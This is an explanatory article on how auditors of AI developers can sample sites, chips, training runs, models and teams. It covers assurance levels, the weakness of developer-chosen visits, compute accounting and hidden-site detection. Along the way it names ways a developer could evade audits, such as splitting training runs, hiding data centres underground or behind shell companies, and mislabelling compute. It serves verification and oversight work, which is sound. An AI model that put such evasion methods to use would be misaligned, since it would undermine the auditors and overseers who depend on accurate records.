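# Sampling designs for audits of AI developers' sites, models and teams

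## What a visit arranged by the developer can and cannot show

An audit of an AI developer is an outside examination of the company's safety and security. The auditors check whether the company's claims about its systems are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. They test models, read internal records and interview staff, and in principle they can also inspect data centres. No audit team can examine everything a large developer owns and does, so it examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. How far that conclusion holds depends on who chose the part and how they chose it.

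*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for audits of "frontier" developers, the companies whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. Its survey of practice up to December 2025 found many kinds of outside assessment, but none that yet amounted to the audits it proposes. Developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that drew on non-public information, and the public rarely saw the contracts.

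### What there is to inspect

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at three things together: computing hardware, models and systems, and governance.

Hardware means the chips and the data centres that house them. An auditor needs to know how many chips the company has, how well it guards them and which projects use them. A company that cannot account for its computing power may keep poor records, or it may be hiding a training run, the long computation that produces a model.

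A developer has more models than products on sale. It keeps checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), research models that only its own staff use, preview versions for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A model used only inside the company can still cause harm, so an audit that covers only the public product misses part of the risk.

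Governance covers the teams and their decisions, including who may approve a release, what staff do after an incident, and whether people follow the written policy when a deadline is close.

There is so much to examine at a developer that an auditor can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this mistake "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor establishes that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier system goes unexamined. The finding about the flagship is true, but it misleads anyone who takes it as typical. A similar mistake can happen with security, because a company may protect its public service well but leave the storage of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) exposed. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the public service's safeguards.

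### Who audits now, and what they see

Government bodies do some of the work. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies found safety problems that developers then fixed. Non-profit groups such as Apollo Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, in Berkeley, California) do more of it, and commercial firms have begun to do it too.

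Most of these evaluators get "black-box" access, which lets them send a model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but not look inside it. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and "white-box" access gives full access to them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators typically had access for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

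METR has gone further than most. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, and none had the right to approve the final report. But any company could leave silently before approving the release of its information, and each could redact whatever it liked. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relations with the companies influenced the pilot's design, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment.

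The deepest engagement was METR's work at Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026. METR interviewed employees and worked with internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

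Anthropic has also begun to let outsiders work inside the company. In September 2026 it announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would follow models through training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to employees (Engadget, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Anthropic said at the time that standards for the evaluators' scope, access and reporting did not yet exist.

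These arrangements differ greatly in depth, but in all of them the company supplies the material or grants access to it. METR's summary of the four-company pilot lists what each participant provided and describes no random selection of sites, teams or records.

An auditor who sees only what the company hands over can still catch weak arguments and honest mistakes, and can confirm that a safeguard exists where the company says it does. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 with access to a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's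 research. Concealment is much harder to catch when the company decides what the auditor sees.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know which of these things it could have detected. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
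|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several model versions; some internal documents; written statements by the company | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled systems or processes; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs |
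| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, for instance through compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several independently selected audit teams; short-notice and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

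They consider METR's October 2025 review among the first audits at AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, around $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

Sampling starts to matter at AAL-2. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests and reads a sample of its logs, and can then say with some confidence whether practice matched policy in those areas, but can say little about the others. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors at this level assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, and they cannot detect problems in what they did not sample. The first assumption is doubtful if the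 company helped choose the areas.

The tools that would test these assumptions appear only at the scheme's higher levels. Random sampling of logs is among the safeguards for the highest levels of assurance, along with whistleblower channels and a full accounting of computing power. Short-notice and unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4. In January 2026 the authors judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible yet. They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

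Many of the obstacles to the top levels are technical, such as the need for cryptographic records of training and hardware that can prove what it ran. Random sampling does not require this technology. An AAL-2 auditor with a decent list of teams or release decisions, and the right to choose from it, could draw a random sample today and would then have a reason to call it representative. The sample would still miss undisclosed systems, since they are not on the list.

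### The White House Accord

American developers have promised outside audits, though in general terms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary agreement ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers, under which the companies are to run internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

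On 3 December, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and, according to CNA (2026), agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

The clause on auditors, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits the companies to independent assessments of whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Neither that clause nor the other three specifies who chooses the sites, models or teams to be assessed, and the commitments that CNA lists do not either. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord also lacks auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing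 methods and any duty to publish, and does not provide for the government to select or approve the auditors. A company could therefore meet the December date by hiring a reputable firm and showing it one well-run team.

Desai (2026) raises a similar worry in *Schellman CEO*, describing an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord's wording supports her concern.

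State law may fill some of the gaps. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions safety audits in Illinois and new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Both are separate from legal powers of entry.

### Populations, lists and samples

In statistical terms, a *unit* is one thing that an auditor can draw and inspect, such as a data centre, a chip, a training run, a model version, a team or a safety decision. The *population* is all the units that the audit's conclusion is meant to cover. If the conclusion concerns "the company's release decisions in 2026", the population is every release decision of that year, including any that would embarrass the company.

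An auditor draws a sample from a list of the population, called the *sampling frame*, which may be incomplete. If the frame is the company's register of models, a research model that the company never registered belongs to the population but cannot appear in the sample.

In a *probability sample*, the auditor selects units by chance, and every unit on the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection, called its *inclusion probability*. This probability can differ between units. An auditor may give large data centres a higher chance than small ones and correct for this afterwards, because the chances are known.

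In a *developer-selected visit*, the company chooses what to show, when to show it, or both. Some units have no chance of being selected, and the auditor does not know which. A larger sample does not help, because management can leave out the same bad team with every pick. Forty teams picked by management may therefore give a worse picture of the company than ten chosen at random.

The last term, *detection probability*, is the chance that an audit finds at least one defective unit when a stated number of them exist. A unit is defective if it breaks the rule or contradicts the claim under audit. If one of a developer's ten data centres is defective and the auditor picks one at random to visit, the detection probability is 10%, provided the inspector would recognise the defect there. If the developer knows which centre is defective and chooses a different one for the visit, the probability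 is zero.

### What a clean visit is worth

To see how much this matters, suppose that before any visit a well-informed outsider puts the chance that a developer is hiding a violation at 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Imagine 1,000 such developers, of which 300 hide a violation and 700 do not.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers are hiding a violation and the other 700 are honest. If each developer chooses the site, all 1,000 visits come out clean, because the 300 also have clean sites to show. A clean visit therefore leaves the chance that a developer is hiding a violation at 30%.

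If the auditors now draw random samples large enough for a 90% detection probability, they catch 270 of the 300 violators. The other 30 get clean results, as do the 700 honest developers, so 30 of the 730 developers with clean results are hiding a violation. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a developer is hiding a violation from 30% to 4.1%.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a violation before the visit and *d* the detection probability, the chance after a clean visit is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). With *p* at 30% the formula gives:

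| Detection probability | Clean visits per 1,000 | Violators among them | Chance of a violation after a clean visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the developer picks a clean site) | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 10% (one of ten sites by lot) | 970 | 270 | 28% |
| 50% | 850 | 150 | 18% |
| 90% | 730 | 30 | 4% |
| 99% | 703 | 3 | 0.4% |

The second row shows that the draw must be large enough as well as random. If only one of ten sites is defective, visiting one site chosen at random is barely better than a guided tour.

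The calculation assumes that a violator can always show a clean site. This is false if the violation extends across the whole company or if management does not know where its own problems are. If a violator can show a clean site only four times in five, a visit has a 20% chance of detecting the violation, and a clean visit lowers the probability of a violation from 30% to about 26%. An arranged visit is therefore slightly more useful against carelessness than against deceit. But a company with time to prepare can clean up a site for the day, even a server room, which pushes the figure back towards 30%.

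The second assumption is that the audit never flags an honest developer. Relaxing it hardly changes the value of a clean result. If the random audit wrongly flags 5% of honest developers, the chance of a violation after a clean result rises from 4.1% to 4.3%. False alarms matter more when the audit flags a developer, because a flag is then no longer proof of a violation. At a 5% rate, the auditors flag 270 violators and 35 honest developers, so about one alarm in nine is wrong and each needs checking.

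### Three aims

An audit of an AI developer may have any of three purposes, and how the auditor should sample depends on the purpose.

One use of sampling is to estimate how common a failure is. Suppose a developer made 400 release decisions in a year and the auditor wants to know how many skipped a required safety review. If the auditor draws 80 decisions at random, each equally likely to be chosen, and 8 skipped the review, the best estimate is 10%, or about 40 decisions, and the auditor can calculate the margin of error. The method needs a probability sample and a fair number of units. Small samples and loosely worded questions make an estimate unreliable even when everyone is honest. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, judged that a survey the company had cited on its use of models was little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the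 sample size and partly because of how the company had framed the questions.

Another purpose of an audit is to find at least one serious violation, if there is one. A single secret training run above an agreed limit would matter however orderly the rest of the company was. For this purpose, it makes sense for the auditor to look first where suspicion is strongest or where a failure would do the most damage, which is called risk-based selection. But the results can't be used to estimate how common violations are. If an auditor picks 80 decisions because they look bad and finds that eight of them are, it doesn't follow that 10% of all decisions are bad.

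The remaining purpose is to deter violations, which depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to be caught. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by skipping a safeguard and lose $50 million if an auditor found out. If it weighs only the money, it will comply once it puts the chance of discovery above 20%. Every unit must therefore face some risk of inspection, because a company that knows which sites are exempt can put the violation there. When the developer selects the sites to be visited, it can exempt any site it wants, and a larger penalty would not deter violations there.

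## Choosing the units and building a complete list of them

A data centre or a team can be selected for inspection only if it is on the list the auditor samples from. The auditor therefore has to decide what kind of unit to list, and then make sure the list is complete.

### The claim decides the unit

The units an auditor needs to list depend on the developer's claim. If the developer claims that it has not used its computing power for any training run above an agreed limit, the auditor needs a list of sites and a list of chips. If it claims that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses it, the units are training runs and model versions. If the claim is about safety practice, such as that it releases no model without a safety review, the units are teams and logged decisions.

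The choice of unit affects an audit's result even when everyone is honest. If a company has tested nine of its ten models, and each tested model has one version while the untested model has 11, the company has tested 90% of its models and 45% of its versions. Both figures are correct, so an auditor who reports one has to state the unit.

A loose definition does more damage when it leaves units off the list. If a "site" is a building that the developer owns, the list omits rented data centres, even though rented chips train models as well as owned ones. A safer definition covers any place where the developer's computing runs, whoever owns the chips or the building.

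Companies can also split a training run. If the agreed limit is 10²⁶ operations, a company could perform 6 × 10²⁵, save the model, and begin a "new" run of the same size from the saved copy. Neither run exceeds the limit, but the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An auditor can prevent this by defining a run as all the computation that went into one set of weights.

That definition also has to hold across buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that spreading training over many sites will soon reduce efficiency very little, and conclude that checks must extend to small data centres.

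Names are an unreliable way to list teams and models. If a team fails a review and management renames it in a reorganisation, next year's auditor finds no team with a bad record. It is safer to track teams by their people and responsibilities than by name. A list of product names also misses in-house models that never got one. Listing every set of weights that anyone at the company can run avoids this.

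A recent US export rule shows how a definition can deal with splitting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, released the rule on 16 November 2026 to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide such a company with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, even if the link is only digital, as long as the sites share resources or balance workloads as one. A customer therefore can't stay under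 the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of three buildings linked in this way.

### An invented developer

A hypothetical developer has 40 sites, four of them very large, and the 40 sites hold 400,000 chips in total. It has 60 teams and logged 500 training runs in the past year. The company keeps its own list of each kind of unit, and an auditor can check each list against other records.

| Unit | Number | The developer's own list | Records to check it against |
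|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 40 | Property register | Leases, electricity bills, fuel and generator contracts |
| Chip | 400,000 | Asset register | Invoices, shipping papers, suppliers' sales records |
| Training run | 500 | Job logs of the computing clusters | Chip-hours, cloud bills, stored model weights |
| Team | 60 | Organisation chart | Payroll, contractors' invoices, entry-badge records |

The most useful records are those that someone outside the company keeps for their own purposes. A utility, for example, wants to be paid for every kilowatt-hour, so it has no reason to leave a data centre out of its records.

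### Official registers of data centres and chips

A complete government register would save the auditor much of this work, but the United States does not have one for data centres. The closest thing to it is a survey that the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency wants yearly energy data from every data centre with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, and expects about 1,400 respondents. An H100 needs roughly 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, so one megawatt can power about 770 of them. The smallest sites in the survey would therefore be about the size that the new export rule treats as significant.

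It is unclear from the November notice whether companies would have to answer, although the agency's head wrote in April that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). EIA would publish only totals, so an auditor could not look up a company's sites. The auditor could still ask the developer for copies of its filings and compare them with the property register.

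A list of companies may not provide a complete list of their data centres. For its pilot studies earlier in the year, EIA identified 196 companies with data centres in three regions and asked each to report on at least one of those sites (EIA, 2026), so a company with a dozen could answer in full by describing one.

Records of chips are even patchier. BIS has records of the quantities and buyers that exporters list in licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that these records add up past shipments and do not show what is at a site today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs either. The Data Center Validated End User programme required some foreign data centres to keep such logs and report twice a year, but the November rule abolished it.

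Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set up a central registry of exported chips, listing each chip's serial number and owner, from which it could pick chips at random to check. They expect difficulty with chips that change hands abroad, because BIS would need help from resellers and foreign governments.

Congress may soon require something similar. By early December 2026 its leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. That would help an auditor with a developer's foreign sites, but the act would not cover chips that a US developer buys and uses at home.

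A few narrower reporting duties apply in particular countries. According to Katten, the November rule lets companies ship advanced chips without a licence to US-headquartered companies in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but requires monthly reports on those shipments. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

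Nvidia also collects data on where its chips are, through a tool called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November it announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers just over 100,000 chips (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*), a quarter of the number the invented developer has. Nvidia does not automatically receive the location of every customer's chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

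For now, an auditor has to compile the lists from the records of the developer and the firms it does business with.

### Putting the lists together

The developer's payments are a sensible starting point for listing its sites and chips. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but server builders such as Dell and Super Micro sell many more inside finished machines, and distributors and resellers handle others. An auditor who asks only Nvidia for its sales will miss these indirect purchases. The developer's payment ledger should show them all, along with direct purchases, rent and cloud bills, unless another company made the payments. If the developer is publicly traded, its published accounts also give totals for leases and purchase commitments, which the auditor can compare with the ledger.

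An auditor can use electricity bills to find sites that the property register leaves out. This works less well than it used to because many new data centres generate their own power. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* cites a count of at least 46 data centres that do this, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. The auditor needs gas contracts and turbine invoices to find those sites.

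The list of training runs comes from the job logs, which are kept automatically by the software that assigns chips to tasks. Jobs don't match runs one to one, because a run that crashes and restarts 30 times appears as 31 jobs, and a single job may train several small models. Someone at the company therefore had to group the jobs to arrive at 500 runs, and the auditor should repeat the grouping on a few weeks of the raw log.

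If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own record of their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how providers already track chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing. Each provider's records cover only its own machines, so they leave out any chips that the developer runs itself. Regulators cannot supply the missing records. The EU AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the US all rely on figures that developers report, with no independent technical check that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

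A model registry lists only the models that someone remembered to register. Weights are harder to overlook, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. An auditor can search the company's storage for weight files and also list every model that has recently answered a request from a customer or an employee. Every model found by either method should have an entry in the registry.

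Payroll is a better starting point for listing teams than the organisation chart. Everyone on the payroll should belong to one of the 60 teams, and people who don't may form a team that the chart leaves out. Contractors are not on the payroll, so the auditor has to add them from invoices.

Decisions are the hardest units to list, because a manager's spoken approval can leave no record. The auditor can work backwards by listing every change to the models that customers or staff could use, then asking for a record of the decision behind each change. If nobody can produce one, either the decision wasn't logged or nobody approved the release.

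### Testing what is already known

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks in the search for undeclared computing. The first, which is much easier, is to account for everything that happens in the known data centres. The second is to make sure there are no hidden ones.

Financial auditors test a stock list in two directions, and the same method works for chips. In the first, the auditor picks entries in the asset register and looks for those chips in the building, which exposes chips that are no longer there. In the second, the auditor picks racks in the building and looks up their chips in the register. Only the second test can expose unlisted chips, because a developer with 1,000 unlisted chips in a back room could still produce every chip on its register.

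The same check works for other units. An auditor can pick a cluster and an hour at random and ask which run was using the chips, or pick names from the entry-badge records and ask which team each person belongs to.

Auditors can also use totals to test whether the register is complete. Suppose invoices and leases show that the invented developer has acquired 425,000 chips, and disposal papers show that 15,000 of them were sold or scrapped. Another 6,000 are in storage. That leaves 404,000 that should be in use, but the register lists 400,000.

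Part of a 1% gap, or 4,000 of the developer's 400,000 chips, may be ordinary record-keeping error. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate the developer would replace 1,800 chips a year, and late paperwork could account for those. The other 2,200 would need a different explanation, and they are nearly three times the 750 chips in the export rule. The auditor should set the acceptable gap as a number of chips, because even a small percentage of 400,000 is a lot of computing power.

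The auditor can do a similar calculation for time. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre records what its chips did, inspectors verify the record, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The invented developer's chips provide about 3.5 billion chip-hours a year (400,000 chips × 8,760 hours). The auditor subtracts the hours logged for training, serving customers, maintenance and idle time.

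How much an unexplained remainder matters depends on the size of run that the auditor is looking for. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible figure for an H100, the developer needs the following share of its yearly chip-hours:

| Size of hidden run (operations) | Chip-hours needed | Share of the year's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (the EU threshold) | 6.9 million | 0.2% |
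| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 2% |
| 10²⁷ | 694 million | 20% |

If the logs leave 5% of the chip-hours unexplained, the developer could not have hidden a run of 10²⁷ operations in the gap but could have hidden about 25 runs of 10²⁵. Compute accounting is therefore a strong test for the largest runs but a weak one for small runs at a large company.

It also depends on the developer labelling its work honestly. If the developer logs a secret training run as work for customers, the hours still add up. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Software may also be able to recognise training from power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for such classifiers across ten model designs, but nobody was trying to fool them.

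### Looking for hidden sites

These tests can find a building that the auditor does not know about only if its chips or costs appear in the company's books. To find other unknown buildings, the auditor needs information from outside the company.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that governments could use to check on one another, and ways to evade each. Satellites can detect cooling equipment and heat, but a builder can put the data centre underground or pump its heat into a large body of water. Grid data can reveal unusual power use, unless the data centre is inside a power plant. Customs records can show a surge in chip imports, but not chips made locally.

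An auditor of a single company can buy satellite images too, but they are less helpful because a developer can rent a hall in somebody else's data centre, and a picture of the roof does not show the tenants. Power data have a similar weakness, since climate simulations and other heavy computing also use a lot of electricity. Scher and Thiergart think following chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and a run can be spread over many sites.

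Staff may know what the records omit, because even a hidden site needs technicians, engineers who use its chips, and someone to pay the bills. An interviewer can ask engineers which clusters they used in the past year and compare the answers with the list of sites. Baker and colleagues count interviews and whistleblower programmes among the methods that need the least new technology, but they caution that results depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

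Rewards can weaken that loyalty. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill is modeled on a program in finance. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million. A private auditor cannot offer such sums, but it can give staff a confidential way to report a missing site or model.

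### Estimating how many sites are missing

When two independent sources each give part of the list, auditors can use the overlap between them to estimate how many units both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose an auditor tries to count the invented developer's sites before seeing the company's list. Power records show 30 sites and purchase records show 32, with 26 sites in both. Together, the records cover 36 different sites (30 + 32 − 26).

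The power records list 30 sites and the purchase records list 32, with 26 in both. The power records therefore include 81% of the sites in the purchase records. If they include the same share of all sites, the total is about 30 / 0.81, or 37. The two sources together list 36 different sites, so the auditor appears to have missed about one. The usual formula for the margin of error gives an upper limit of about 39 sites. In general, if the sources contain *a* and *b* sites and have *m* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*.

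But the developer has 40 sites. The four that the auditor missed are small rented halls where the landlord buys the electricity and owns the chips, so they had no chance of appearing in either source. The method assumes that a site's absence from one source makes it no more likely to be absent from the other. When the same arrangement keeps a site out of both, the estimate is too low, and the margin of error does not reflect this error.

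The estimate can also be too high. If the power company lists a site by its street address and the supplier uses a code name, the auditor may count one site as two. Missing three of the 26 matches would raise the estimate from 37 to 42. The auditor should therefore check every unmatched site by hand before trusting the result.

A third source can show whether the assumption holds. Rent payments would have led the auditor to all four halls, and finding four sites missing from both earlier sources would have been a clear warning about the estimate. A third source helps more with poor records than with deceit, because a company that wants to hide a site will try to keep it out of every source, for instance by having a shell company rent the hall and pay for everything in it. Capture–recapture can therefore show that a list is incomplete, but an estimate close to the number of sites already found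 does not prove that the list is complete.

### Iraq before 1991

A random sample, however large, provides no information about units missing from the list it was drawn from. Even an auditor who visited all 40 sites on the hypothetical developer's list would have no chance of finding an unlisted 41st site.

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that verifying a declared list can miss what was left off it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep that promise. At the time, each country declared its nuclear material and where it was, and inspectors verified the declaration. During the 1980s the agency regularly checked the material Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors were visiting.

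The extent of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme became clear only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors received much wider powers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. He traces the failure to a system built around declared facilities, which repeatedly missed undeclared ones. More visits to the declared facilities would not have fixed that problem.

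The agency then began to look for what countries had left out. It now analyses satellite images and other information of its own, and accepts tips from national intelligence services. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement from 1997, requires countries that join to declare more, including certain non-nuclear facilities next to nuclear ones, and makes it much easier for inspectors to visit a suspect place that is not on the list. The IAEA also stopped planning its work facility by facility and started from everything it knew about a country's nuclear abilities. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this change as a model for chip inspections.

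As of 2023, Baker found no known major failure of the system in countries that had accepted the Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but few countries are known to have tried to cheat under the Protocol, and an undiscovered programme would not be counted as a failure.

An auditor of an AI developer can copy much of this. The developer can declare rented halls, affiliates and neighbouring buildings along with its main sites, and the contract can let the auditor follow up credible reports about places that are not on the list. Tips from intelligence services are harder to replace, since those services are unlikely to share them with a private firm. Chips also leave no radioactive traces for an inspector to detect. But only a handful of companies make advanced chips, so an auditor with access to their sales records could count the chips the developer received without relying on the developer's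 list.

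## Choosing which sites, models and teams to inspect

Suppose the auditor has a list of the invented developer's 40 sites and can visit eight. The four largest sites hold 55,000 chips each, and the other 36 hold 5,000 on average. How the auditor should choose the eight depends on whether its conclusion is about sites or chips, and on whether it already has reason to suspect some of the sites.

### An equal chance for every site

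In simple random sampling, the auditor numbers the sites from 1 to 40 and draws eight at random. Every site has an inclusion probability of 8/40, or 20%, so the failure rate among the eight is the best estimate of the rate for all 40.

This design needs only a list of the sites, and it works well when the units are similar. But it can, by chance, leave out the sites that matter most. The sample of eight has a 39% probability of including none of the four largest sites, in which case the audit would cover a fifth of the sites but only about a tenth of the chips.

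### Visiting the largest sites every time

To prevent this, the auditor can divide the list into groups of similar units, called strata, and sample each one separately. It puts the four largest sites in one stratum and visits them all, then picks four of the other 36 at random. The eight visits then always cover more than half of the developer's chips. But each smaller site's inclusion probability falls from 20% to 11%, so a developer with something to hide has more reason to put it in a small site.

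Strata are also useful for models and teams. An auditor can separate public models from in-house ones, or research teams from product teams, and inspect some of each. But eight visits can cover only a few strata, and a single visit to a stratum does not show how much the sites in it differ.

The results also need a correction. Suppose three of the four large sites fail a security check, and so does one of the four smaller sites. Half of the visited sites failed, but it would be wrong to conclude that half of all 40 would fail, because the auditor saw every large site and only one in nine of the smaller ones. Each smaller site in the sample therefore has to stand for nine. In general, a unit's weight is 1 divided by its inclusion probability:

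| Stratum | Inclusion probability | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 largest sites | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 36 smaller sites | 1/9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| All 40 sites | | | 4 | 12 |

The estimate is 12 sites, or 30%. This method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws equals the true number. Suppose that three large sites and nine smaller ones would fail. Each of the nine has a one-in-nine chance of selection and counts as nine when drawn, so on average it adds one to the estimate. The average is therefore 3 + 9 = 12. The estimator is no longer unbiased if a site has no chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a site that never appears.

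An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single audit. If nine of the 36 small sites are failing, the auditor has a 45% chance of drawing exactly one of them, which gives the correct estimate. There is a 30% chance of drawing none, which gives an estimate of three failures in total, and a 25% chance of drawing two or more, which gives an estimate of at least 21. Four visits to small sites are too few to measure a failure rate well, however the results are weighted.

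### Drawing by size

The auditor can also make each site's chance of a visit proportional to its number of chips. It lists the 36 smaller sites and numbers their chips from 1 to 180,000, one site after another. Four visits means selecting one chip in every 45,000. The auditor picks a random starting number from 1 to 45,000, say 12,300, and keeps adding 45,000 to get 57,300, 102,300 and 147,300. It then visits the sites that hold those four chips. A site with 9,000 chips has a 20% chance of a visit, and one with 900 chips has a 2% chance.

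This design suits conclusions about computing power, such as what share of the chips run behind the promised safeguards. It also works for training runs if the auditor selects them with probability proportional to chip-hours. A run that used 10 million chip-hours is then a thousand times as likely to be selected as one that used 10,000, unless it is so large that the auditor examines it anyway.

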